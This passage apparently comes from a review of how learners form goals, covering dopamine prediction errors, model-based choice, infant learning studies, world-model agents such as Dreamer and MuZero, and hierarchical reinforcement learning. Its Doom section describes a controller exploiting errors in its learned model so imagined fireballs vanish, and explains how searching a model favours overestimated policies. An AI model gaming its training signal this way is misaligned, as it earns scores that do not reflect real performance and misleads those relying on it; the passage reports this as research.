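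*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal of this kind in mice. Thirsty mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, then went to a port on the left or right for a reward. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This rise shrank as they learned which movement went with which sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement again produced a larger rise. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change dopamine there, although they changed it in another part of the striatum.

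The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose a side. This didn't alter the current choice, but over the session it made them choose the side paired with the stimulation more often. The mice didn't come to prefer or avoid places where they received the stimulation, so the dopamine reinforced the action, apparently without making anything feel better.

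A learner with only this signal does not learn the task. If it goes left half the time when it hears a high tone, repetition strengthens left and right equally, and it keeps choosing at random. In the model, a second learner driven by reward first makes the correct choice more common, and repetition then strengthens whichever choice the agent makes most often. The two together learned faster than the reward learner alone. The results in mice fitted this pattern. Silencing neurons in the tail region had little effect early in training, but consistently affected choices once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. Eleven mice without a working tail region learned more slowly than ten controls, and their performance peaked at a lower level.

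Reward therefore need not strengthen every rule directly. It can shape behaviour for a while, and repetition can then copy the result into a rule that contains no record of what the behaviour was for. A search for the purpose of an agent's rules, like the one Ruthenis describes, could recover that purpose only by observing what usually followed them. The claim that these particular rules survive devaluation still comes mainly from models of habit. The dopamine signal also has a rival interpretation, because other laboratories found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their mice too, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

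### Two influences on one choice

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task designed to distinguish repeating rewarded actions from using a model. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols. One usually leads to a pink screen and the other to a blue screen, but 30% of the time each leads to the other colour. The person then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change gradually throughout the task, so there is always something to learn.

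Trials with an unusual transition distinguish the two strategies. Suppose you choose the pink symbol, land on the blue screen, which happens 30% of the time, and win. If reward simply strengthens what you did, you'll choose the pink symbol again. If you use a model, you'll switch to the blue symbol, because it leads to the blue screen 70% of the time. If the win raises your estimate for the blue screen by 0.2, the pink symbol gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the blue symbol gains 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

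Seventeen adults did 201 trials each, and as a group they used both model-free and model-based learning. Reward made 14 of them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition, and 10 showed the effect of using a model. In a combined model of their choices, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction, roughly in the proportions that best explained people's choices. Researchers had previously thought that this activity reflected a purely model-free TD error. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not have a separate model-free learner.

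A person can also look model-based in this kind of task without planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a fixed rule such as "if the last win was on blue, choose the blue symbol" can produce the same pattern. This simple rule is flexible because its condition includes where the reward came from, which a person has to remember. The model-free share is also uncertain, because Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received fuller instructions made mostly model-based choices. Some of the apparently model-free repetition may therefore come from misunderstanding the task. According to de Wit and colleagues, people's model-based scores predict how well they respond to devaluation, but their model-free scores don't predict habits.

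### Whether people store where things lead

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people choose as an agent with a successor representation would. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the basic procedure. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences only from the middle pictures onward. In one condition, the rewards have swapped places. In the other, the final pictures have swapped places and each has kept its own reward. Finally, people choose which of the original first pictures they would rather start from.

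The correct answer reverses in both conditions. An agent that stores only values fails in both, a planner with an up-to-date model succeeds in both, and an agent with a successor representation succeeds only when the rewards swap.

People fell between these patterns. They often adjusted to both changes, but adjusted better when the rewards had changed than when the route had. Momennejad and colleagues took this as evidence that people use stored successor predictions, together with some planning or mental replay that can correct them.

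A planner that learns routes more slowly than rewards would show the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulated such a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After one look at swapped rewards, the planner's estimates move 90% of the way to the new values, so its preference reverses. After one look at swapped pictures, they move only 30% of the way, and it takes a second look to get just past halfway. Longer retraining should therefore help this planner, whereas a rigid successor representation would fail however often people saw the later pictures. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that it is also unknown how people acquire such a representation.

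### Kicking at a mobile

Adults have years of experience of wanting things before they attempt these tasks, but with babies, researchers can sometimes see an effect before the baby has had any chance to want it. Carolyn Rovee-Collier developed a method in the late 1960s in which a researcher ties a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that harder kicks move the mobile more. Babies of two or three months typically double or triple their rate of kicking within minutes. Babies who see the mobile move regardless of what they do don't show this increase, so excitement at seeing it move doesn't explain the increase on its own.

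The baby was already kicking before it had the goal of moving the mobile, if it ever had that goal. The mobile moved, and the baby then kicked more. Shard theory describes this kind of history. But a reinforced reflex alone would also produce more kicking, and in 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues got the same increase, specific to the tethered limb, from a simulated baby that had no representation of cause and effect.

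Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso looked for better evidence in 2023 by tracking the movements of both the mobile and babies aged three to four months. They recorded the babies before, during and after their connection to the mobile, and also while an experimenter moved it. In some babies, movement increased in a sudden burst, which the researchers interpret as the moment of discovery. Pausing also mattered, because a baby who stops and sees the mobile stop learns something that kicking alone can't teach. The group was small and the babies differed a lot, so the study supports the claim that discovery can be abrupt but doesn't show that it always is. A burst could also come from positive feedback, in which more movement makes the mobile more exciting and so leads to more movement.

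Averaging across individuals hides such jumps. Suppose ten babies each jump from 10 kicks a minute to 25, with a different baby jumping each minute. The average then rises smoothly by 1.5 kicks a minute for ten minutes, although no baby learned gradually. Charles Gallistel and colleagues argued in 2004 that many smooth learning curves in animals arise this way. The slow, steady strengthening in most theories of reinforcement may therefore describe groups better than individuals.

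### Cloths, hidden toys and cartoons

Jean Piaget, who based his stages of infancy largely on observations of his own three children, thought that babies begin to separate goals from means at around eight months. From about four months, a baby who has produced an interesting effect by accident tries to produce it again. Piaget didn't count this as fully intentional, because the baby discovers the goal only after reaching it. Later, the baby wants something first and then looks for a way to get it. At seven and a half months, for example, his son Laurent hit Piaget's hand aside to reach a matchbox behind it.

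Peter Willatts studied this change more systematically in the 1980s and 1990s by placing a toy out of reach on the far end of a cloth. In one study he tested the same infants at six, seven and eight months. At six months, they often pulled the cloth, but many played with it and picked up the toy only if it happened to come within reach. By eight months, they tended to keep their eyes on the toy, pull the cloth promptly and grasp the toy. They did this less when the toy lay beside the cloth. This comparison is a simple route test, because a baby who pulls cloths for fun should pull in both cases.

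Babies reach for toys months before they use cloths to get them, so in one sense the goal clearly came first. They may still have discovered the means by accident. When a baby pulls the cloth for its own sake, the toy comes closer, and seeing it there triggers the reach the baby already makes, which gets the toy. This closely resembles Pope and Turner's story of the baby who happens to turn round and sees the juice. Willatts's observations fit this explanation, though they can't rule out that some babies worked out the solution.

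At about the same age, infants fail another route test. A baby who has found a toy several times under one cover, then sees it hidden under another, often reaches for the first cover. Adele Diamond followed 25 infants and found that the delay between hiding and reaching needed to cause this error grew by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to over ten seconds at twelve months. In 1998 Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman found that infants who make the error still look longer when a toy turns up in the wrong place. Their world model apparently held the right location while their reaching followed an old rule, so an agent can have the information it needs and still follow a rule that doesn't depend on it.

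Devaluation seems harder for small children. In a 2008 experiment by Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson, children touched pictures on a screen to see cartoon clips, then watched one clip until it became boring. Children over about two then touched that clip's picture less often, but younger children did not. Toddlers bored by a cartoon are hard to compare with babies pulling a cloth, but the results suggest that children may become sensitive to the route a year or more before they become sensitive to the outcome's current worth. If so, the baby in the juice room might be able to reach a moved pouch long before it would avoid a bitter one.

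### Learning to walk

In 2012, Karen Adolph and colleagues counted steps and falls while infants of 12 to 19 months played freely. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, an infant active for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times. Infants with more walking experience travelled further and fell less. Novice walkers covered more ground than experienced crawlers and fell at a similar rate, which may be why infants who crawl well keep trying to walk.

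Justine Hoch, Sinclaire O'Grady and Adolph compared 15-month-olds in a room full of toys with others in a room without any. The two groups walked the same amount, though the toys changed where the infants went. Much of infants' walking practice therefore doesn't seem to be aimed at a destination. The movement itself may be rewarding, and infants can later use the skill to get somewhere in particular.

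What infants learn can stay tied to one way of moving. Adolph found that new crawlers went headlong down slopes that were too steep for them, and learned over weeks to avoid these slopes. When the same infants began to walk, they set off down impossibly steep slopes again and had to relearn to avoid them. If they had stored "this slope is dangerous" in a world model shared by crawling and walking, the knowledge should have carried over at least in part. What they learned looks more like a set of rules whose conditions included the infant's own posture.

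### What infants bring with them

Some goals, or at least some rewards, are present before any of this learning. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns under three days old a dummy connected to a tape recorder. The length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the baby heard its mother's voice or another woman's, and eight of the ten babies shifted their pauses in the direction that produced their mother's voice. The babies already liked her voice, probably from hearing it in the womb, and learned how to produce it within a single session. Newborns also prefer sweet tastes and turn towards patterns that resemble faces.

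These starting preferences limit how far infant studies can support any account of goals forming in a learner that begins almost blank. The mobile works as a reward because babies already like to watch things move, and they can discover that kicking moves it because they already kick. A robot with random weights and a reward for gripping a pouch has neither advantage. But none of the inborn biases is specific to a mobile, a cloth or a matchbox, so infants evidently build those particular goals and means from experience, starting with inherited likings and movements.

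## Agents that learn a world model and act through a small policy

Engineers can train a computer program's world model without any reward, add a very small policy, and measure how well the agent does with parts of the model removed. This is similar to giving a baby a finished world model and then watching it learn its first useful rule, which nobody can do.

### A controller with 867 adjustable numbers

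Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did this with a simulated racing car. Their agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, called z. A memory network read each z together with the car's action, and learned to predict a probability distribution for the next z. To do this it kept 256 numbers of its own, called h, and updated them at every frame. The third part, the controller, chose the actions:

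a = W[z h] + b

Each of the policy's three outputs (steering, acceleration and braking) was a weighted sum of the 288 numbers in z and h, plus a constant. That makes 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.8 million in the two networks.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 drives in which the car acted at random, and trained the two networks on the recordings. They used the reward only to train the controller, with an evolution strategy, which tries many versions of W and b and shifts towards those that earn the most reward. This method needs only the total reward for each drive, so there is no need to work out which turns of the wheel produced it. It suits small policies, with a few thousand numbers at most.

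| What the controller used | Average score over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| The current frame (z) | 632 ± 251 |
| The current frame, with an extra layer in the controller | 788 ± 141 |
| The current frame and the memory network's state (z and h) | 906 ± 21 |

The task counts as solved at a score of 900, and the best earlier score was 838. When the controller received only z, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Making the controller more complicated added 156 points, while giving the simple controller access to h added 274 and made the driving far more consistent. This is fairly direct evidence that a simple rule can do well without any planning if it uses a good model of how things change over time.

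The experiment leaves open whether the car benefited from prediction or just from memory. One frame doesn't show how fast the car is going, so h could have helped simply by supplying its speed. The controller that used h also had 867 parameters, while the one without it had 99.

### Practising inside the model, and exploiting its errors

In a second experiment, the controller was trained only inside the model. The task came from the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the agent has to dodge them for as long as it can. The memory network learned to predict both what the agent would see in the next frame and whether it would die, so its predictions could replace the game during training. Ha and Schmidhuber then tested the controller in the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 steps on average, above the 750 at which the task counts as solved. *A Survey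 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as the first work to make such training succeed at scale from images, and a revival of a design that Schmidhuber published in 1990.

In early runs, however, the controller learned to exploit errors in the model. It moved in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

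The researchers reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model produces one of the less likely next frames:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, longer than agents trained at the two lowest temperatures. At 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, so the agent had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder and less predictable than the real one, so a trick that exploited a particular error in the world model rarely worked more than once.

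A policy can exploit a model's errors even when the model is accurate almost everywhere. Suppose a training procedure compares 1,000 policies, and the model correctly predicts that 999 of them will survive for between 200 and 1,100 steps. It predicts 2,100 steps for the last policy, which would really survive for 200. The procedure picks that policy, because searching for the highest predicted score also favours policies that the model overestimates. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could find such errors especially easily because it read h, the internal state of the simulated game, which an ordinary player never sees. An agent trained inside its world model can therefore learn to control something that exists only in that model.

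A related problem is that recordings of random behaviour cover only the places that random behaviour reaches. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, improves its model with the new data, and practises in the model.

### Dreamer

The Dreamer agents work in this loop. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented the third version, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025. DreamerV3 trains its vision and memory together as one model. At each step, a sequence network updates a running summary of the past from its previous value, the previous code and the previous action:

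h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

An encoder combines the summary h with the new image x to produce the code z. Another network, the dynamics predictor, predicts z from h alone. Once its predictions are good enough, the agent can use them in place of the encoder's codes and run the model forward without images. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward r and whether the episode continues (c).

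Three losses train the model. In the formulas below, q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p stands for the other networks' predictions. "Fixed" marks whatever a loss treats as a given and does not adjust:

prediction loss = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[fixed q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ fixed p(z | h)])

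total = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss makes the codes informative. The dynamics loss moves the guess towards the code, and the representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, moves the code towards the guess so that codes become easier to predict. If this went too far, the encoder could give every image of the juice room the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but contain no information. The max(1, …) guards against this by switching both losses off once the mismatch between guess and code is small.

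The agent practises from remembered real situations. Starting from one of them, the model and the policy imagine about 15 steps, and the agent calculates a target for each step, working backwards from the end:

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

Here v′ is the value estimate for the next state, R′ is the target for the next state, λ is 0.95 and γ is 0.997. At the last step, the target is the value estimate. Suppose the robot imagines pulling the door open and then extending its arm, which puts its gripper around the pouch. It values that last state at 0.8 and the open door at 0.2, and it gets no reward on the way. Ignoring the discount, the open door's target is 0.8 and the shut door's is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.77. One imagined sequence is enough to credit the door pull, whereas a one-step TD update would have given the shut door a target of 0.2.

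Imagined sequences are short because errors accumulate. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right has an 86% chance of getting 15 steps in a row right, but only a 37% chance of getting 100 right. The value estimate covers the rewards expected after the imagined steps. Chu and colleagues treat predicting single steps and usefully simulating many steps as separate levels of capability for a similar reason.

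The value network learns to predict the distribution of R. The policy network minimises

−[(R − v) / max(1, S)] ln π(a | s) − ηH

The first term is the policy-gradient rule with a baseline. S is the spread between low and high targets, and dividing by it lets the same settings work whether a game's rewards are single points or thousands. H measures how random the policy is, and η is a small constant (0.0003), so the last term maintains some exploration.

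When DreamerV3 acts, it encodes the image, updates h, and samples an action from the policy, without searching. So it isn't planning at that moment, although it used its model to train the policy beforehand. It would therefore have mixed results on the two tests for goal-directed behaviour. If the robot tasted bitter juice, its reward predictor could learn the change, but its policy would not have changed, so the robot would fetch juice on the next attempt. If it first had time to practise in imagination, it could stop fetching juice without making another trip. It should handle a moved pouch at once if it saw the move and had trained with pouches in various places. It would need imagined practice again to adapt to a newly blocked door. Russek and colleagues' agent that replayed remembered steps between trials had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

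Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. The best known is finding a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. The researchers simplified the controls for breaking blocks and making tools. The agent got a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond during 100 million steps, and none of the comparison agents did. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

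The researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. One tested which learning signals shape the world model. On 14 tasks, they stopped either reward and value predictions or image reconstruction from shaping the model's codes. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Much like Tolman's rats, the agent got most of what it needed from learning about its surroundings, whether or not they were related to reward. Other ablations showed that each stabilising technique mattered on some tasks, especially the treatment of the dynamics and representation losses.

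### Learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 never acts in the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. Training has three phases. In the first, a network learns to compress the video, and a large transformer learns to predict the compressed frames. The researchers add noise to the codes, and the transformer learns to recover the clean ones, ẑ, from the noisy codes and the actions. In its simplest form the loss is

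w(τ)‖ẑ − z‖², with w(τ) = 0.1 + 0.9τ

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The weight concentrates learning on codes with less noise, because a network that sees almost pure noise can do little better than guess the average frame. A further term teaches the transformer to remove noise in larger jumps, so it needs only 4 passes per frame where earlier methods used 64.

In the second phase, small networks attached to the transformer learn to copy the human players' actions and to predict reward for a given task. The transformer can't use the task information when it predicts future frames. Otherwise it might learn that players with the task "get a diamond" tend to find diamonds, and predict diamonds whatever the agent does.

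In the third phase, the transformer stays fixed while the small policy and value networks train in imagination. This arrangement resembles Ha and Schmidhuber's, on a far larger scale. For each imagined action, the method uses only the sign of R − v, so a slight improvement and a huge one have equal weight. To keep behaviour reasonable, Hafner and colleagues also penalise the policy for moving too far from the copied human behaviour. This penalty probably also limits the exploitation of model errors, because the model should be most accurate where people played. No real experience would correct those errors during this phase.

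The researchers ran 1,000 one-hour episodes in new Minecraft worlds. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that copied the same players using Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. Copying worked better from Dreamer's world model than from Gemma 3, and practice in imagination then raised success further and made the agent faster. Its advantage grew with the difficulty of the milestone. (The 0.7% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because the controls, the length of the episodes and the training data all differed.)

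The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of tasks to follow, so it did not work out the whole route to the diamond by itself. The next section covers designs that produce their own subgoals, including hierarchical world models.

To test the model separately, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. Most of the model's knowledge came from video alone. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still predicted the effects of actions at least 85% as well as it did with all of them, on both of the image-accuracy measures used. But the model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so a robot with such a model would have no record of a pouch that somebody put in a cupboard a minute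 earlier.

### How much search adds

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model and uses it to search before every move. It simulates many short sequences of moves from the current position, spending more time on the promising ones, and picks the move that the search explored most often. Its policy then learns to imitate the result of the search.

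MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and the moves that the search will choose, not to reconstruct images. Its internal states therefore needn't represent anything that hasn't affected reward. This saves computation, but it might be a drawback if an object that had never affected reward, such as a cake, suddenly became valuable.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played the board game Go better the longer it searched, up to about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 imagined sequences per move. MuZero still played well when it chose moves from its policy alone, and the researchers suggested that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. In 2021 Jessica Hamrick and colleagues removed search from different stages of MuZero on a range of tasks. They found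 that search helped mainly during training, by giving the policy better targets and better experience to learn from, and usually added much less when the trained agent chose its actions.

DreamerV3's results agree with this. Without searching, it beat MuZero overall on 57 Atari games while using much less computing power. Each agent did better on some games. DreamerV3 scored about 409,000 to MuZero's 127,000 on Star Gunner, but about 24,000 to MuZero's 51,000 on Ms Pac-Man. The two agents also differ in their models and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of search. Search probably helps most when an exact sequence of moves matters and the model is accurate, as in Go. For much of ordinary play, a rule that acts on a good internal state seems to be nearly enough.

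### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The designers of DreamerV3 and MuZero built world models into them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents of any design, because it depends only on the choices they make. The environment must have a finite number of states and transition probabilities that never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the state completely and have at least two actions.

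Each subgoal specifies some states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem then requires the agent to be fairly good at every goal of up to n subgoals in a row:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The standard is relative, so an agent can meet it even on goals where the best possible agent almost always fails.

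The bet on twenty pulls of the sticky cupboard door, which opens 70% of the time, shows why competence limits how wrong an agent's information can be. The table gives the chance of winning with each button, and the last column gives the worse chance as a share of the better one:

| k | At most k (green) | More than k (red) | Worse ÷ better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
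| 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

An agent with δ = 0.1 can press the worse button only where the ratio is at least 0.9. None of these rows reaches that, so the agent must switch from red to green exactly at 14. An agent with δ = 0.5 can press either button at 13 and 14, but must still press red at 12 and green at 15, so an observer can only narrow its switch to a small range. With 200 pulls, that agent's range is about 137 to 142, which is within two percentage points of the true value.

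A bet on N pulls uses n = 2N + 1 subgoals, one for the button and two for each pull (making it and getting the right result). In terms of pulls, the error bound from Richens and colleagues' theorem becomes

√(p(1 − p)/N) ÷ √(1 − δ)

The first part is the standard deviation of the fraction of openings in N pulls. To halve the bound, the agent must handle bets on four times as many pulls. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 only triples the bound, so even an agent that performs much worse than the best must have accurate information if it maintains the same relative performance on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If the door's handle comes off once in 1,000 pulls, then with 50 pulls and δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so an agent could meet the condition without knowing that handles come off.

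Real agents usually fail completely at some goals, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested agents that all failed in this way, in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. They also became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

Cifuentes's extension to agents that act at random requires δ to be below one half. Some such limit is necessary because an agent that chooses the button by tossing a coin meets the condition for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about doors. It wins half of its bets whatever the door is like, and no agent can win more than all of them, so it always does at least half as well as the best possible agent. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pulls, Cifuentes's bound is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never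 randomises.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A bet on twenty pulls is a choice among 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of open and shut. Cifuentes proved that competence at goals offering just two sequences is enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goal length n grows, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

### What the theorem leaves open

The goals in the proof demand less skill than they seem to. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the agent can press a button and then wander at random until it happens to reach the door and pull it. In a finite environment where every state is reachable, it will get there with probability 1. Only its first choice, between the buttons, has to be good. The proof therefore shows that an agent competent at these bets has the information to win them, but it shows little about how efficiently the agent can get around a room. An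 agent that always fetches juice by the shortest route could still fail the bets, and then the theorem would not apply to it.

The recovered model also describes the environment, which may differ from what the agent would predict. To recover the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent has one and acts competently according to it. Even a perfect set of transition probabilities can leave out causes. If the handle turns and the latch lifts within the same step, the probabilities don't show whether the handle lifts the latch or the latch turns the handle. An agent could achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing which causes which, and then make mistakes after somebody disconnected the two.

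*General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues about the theorem, concludes that there is "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That conclusion holds if "model-free" means that an agent contains no world model, but it doesn't rule out training an agent by reward alone.

The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its information to plan. One agent could win the bets by simulating twenty pulls, and another by following a stored rule for each value of k. An observer could tell them apart only by looking inside them, as researchers have done with some model-free networks.

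## Agents with skills, subgoals and goals of their own choosing

DreamerV3 chooses a new action at every frame, and Dreamer 4 reached its diamonds by following a list of tasks that researchers wrote. People seem to do neither. Someone who wants juice decides to open the cupboard without deciding separately how to move each finger. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning try to build agents that make some decisions on this longer timescale. Other researchers want agents to choose their own goals.

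### Skills as longer rules

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, described reusable skills in a form that became standard. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical description of an environment in which an agent acts one step at a time.) They called a skill an option, and it has three parts:

- a start condition, which is the set of states in which the agent may begin the option
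- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state the agent reaches.

The juice robot might have an option for opening cupboards. The option can start whenever a shut door is within reach. Its policy moves the arm to the handle, grips and pulls, and the option stops when the door is open. The policy keeps responding throughout, so if the door swings a little, the arm follows it. A single movement also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between skills and single movements in the same way.

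An option therefore has much the same form as a rule such as "if a shut door is within reach, open it", except that the action part is a whole policy. A higher-level policy chooses among options, and its rules can use the same world model as the lower-level rules. For example, it might start the cupboard option only when, according to the model, the pouch is behind that door.

Learning can treat a whole option as one long step. If an option takes k steps, earns rewards r₁ to r_k and stops in state s′, the TD update becomes

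V(s) ← V(s) + α[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s′) − V(s)]

If two five-step options cover a ten-step chain, the first state gains value after two episodes instead of ten.

Options can help even more with exploration. Suppose the robot has four actions and gets a reward only after one particular sequence of 12. If it acts at random, it will find that sequence once in 4¹² = 16,777,216 tries on average. Now suppose it chooses among four skills instead, each lasting four steps, and three of them in the right order produce the same sequence. It has to make only three choices, so choosing at random succeeds once in 4³ = 64 tries on average.

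The example assumes that the robot already has the right skills, that they always work, and that it has few others to choose from. If each skill works 90% of the time, the robot succeeds about once in 88 tries. If it has 100 skills instead of four, it succeeds once in a million tries. The assumption that it has the right skills matters most. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible four-step sequences, so if the robot's four skills are picked at random from these, the chance that they include the three it needs is 1 in 690,880. The chance that it also uses them in the right order is about 1 in 44 million, which is lower than its chance of succeeding with no skills at all.

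An agent usually has to learn good skills from other tasks that share some of the same parts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines option discovery as constructing all three parts of every option, and describes ways to narrow the search. One is to give each option a single objective, such as reaching a certain state, and use that objective to reward its policy during training. Another is to use one network for all the options, which takes the current option as an input, so that what the robot learns about one cupboard handle can help it with the next.

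### A manager and a worker

In 1992, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed "feudal" reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets tasks for a worker and rewards it for completing them, even when a task was a poor choice. The worker can therefore learn to complete tasks before the manager has learned which ones to set.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) combined this idea with a Dreamer-style world model in an agent called Director. Every 8 steps, Director's manager picks a state of the world model as the goal. The worker chooses movements based on the current state and that goal. Both policies learn from trajectories that the world model predicts.

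A state in this model consists of 1,024 numbers, which would be far too many for the manager to set individually. Another network therefore learns to compress states from the agent's past into a code of 8 symbols, each with 8 possible values, and to expand the code back into a state. The manager chooses the 8 symbols. The worker's reward measures how closely its state s matches the goal g:

(g/m) · (s/m), where m is the length of g or s, whichever is longer

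Suppose g is the two-dimensional vector (3, 4), which has length 5. Reaching that state earns 25/25 = 1. The state (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction but has length 1, so it earns only 5/25 = 0.2. It would also earn 1 under a measure that compared only directions.

The worker gets no task reward. The manager gets the task reward and a smaller bonus when the agent reaches states that the compression network reconstructs badly, which are usually unfamiliar. Without this bonus, the manager might keep choosing goals that the worker already reaches easily.

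Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot in four mazes. The robot saw only through its own camera and got a reward only while it was at the goal. Director learned all four mazes, while DreamerV2, which has no hierarchy, learned only the smallest. In another task, an agent had to step on three to six coloured pads in the correct order to get any reward. Director succeeded with every number of pads. DreamerV2 sometimes found the order for three and failed with more, and an agent with an exploration bonus but no hierarchy failed completely with six.

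The world model can turn the manager's goals into pictures. In one maze, the manager's goals were first a view of a purple wall halfway along, then the reward object, and then the brown wall behind it. The manager set fewer intermediate goals as the worker learned to travel further during training.

If juice became bitter, the manager would need more training before it stopped setting juice as a goal. The worker would have nothing to relearn, because it learned only to reach whatever state the manager sets. Director's goals also have two limitations. The manager replaces each goal after 8 steps, whether or not the worker has reached it. Each goal specifies a whole state, so a goal of having a pouch in the gripper would include the position of every chair. The researchers suggested flexible timing and goals that cover only the relevant parts of a state.

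### Subgoals inside a sequence predictor

Director discovers its subgoals by acting, but recordings of skilled behaviour also contain subgoals, even if nobody has marked them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, investigated whether a network would learn these subgoals just by predicting what an expert does next, similarly to how large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. They also wanted an alternative to learning options directly from task reward. They note that one well-known method that does this, the option-critic, often produces degenerate options. For example, an option that runs for the whole episode leaves the higher level with nothing to choose.

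In their grid task, an agent has to step on coloured cells in a set order. The grid is 7 by 7, with eight coloured cells and four walls in random places. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode, and the agent gets a single reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence. If we number the colours from 0 to 7, the experts always visited them in the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7, so each pair acted as one subgoal. Every training task consisted of three pairs. The test task had six:

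0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3

The test required transitions between pairs that appeared in none of the 16 training tasks. After 0-1, for example, the experts went on to 4-5 or 6-7, but never to 2-3. In a harder version, a simulated four-legged robot had to control its eight joints to walk between four coloured areas. Its training tasks had three colours, and its test had four in a new order.

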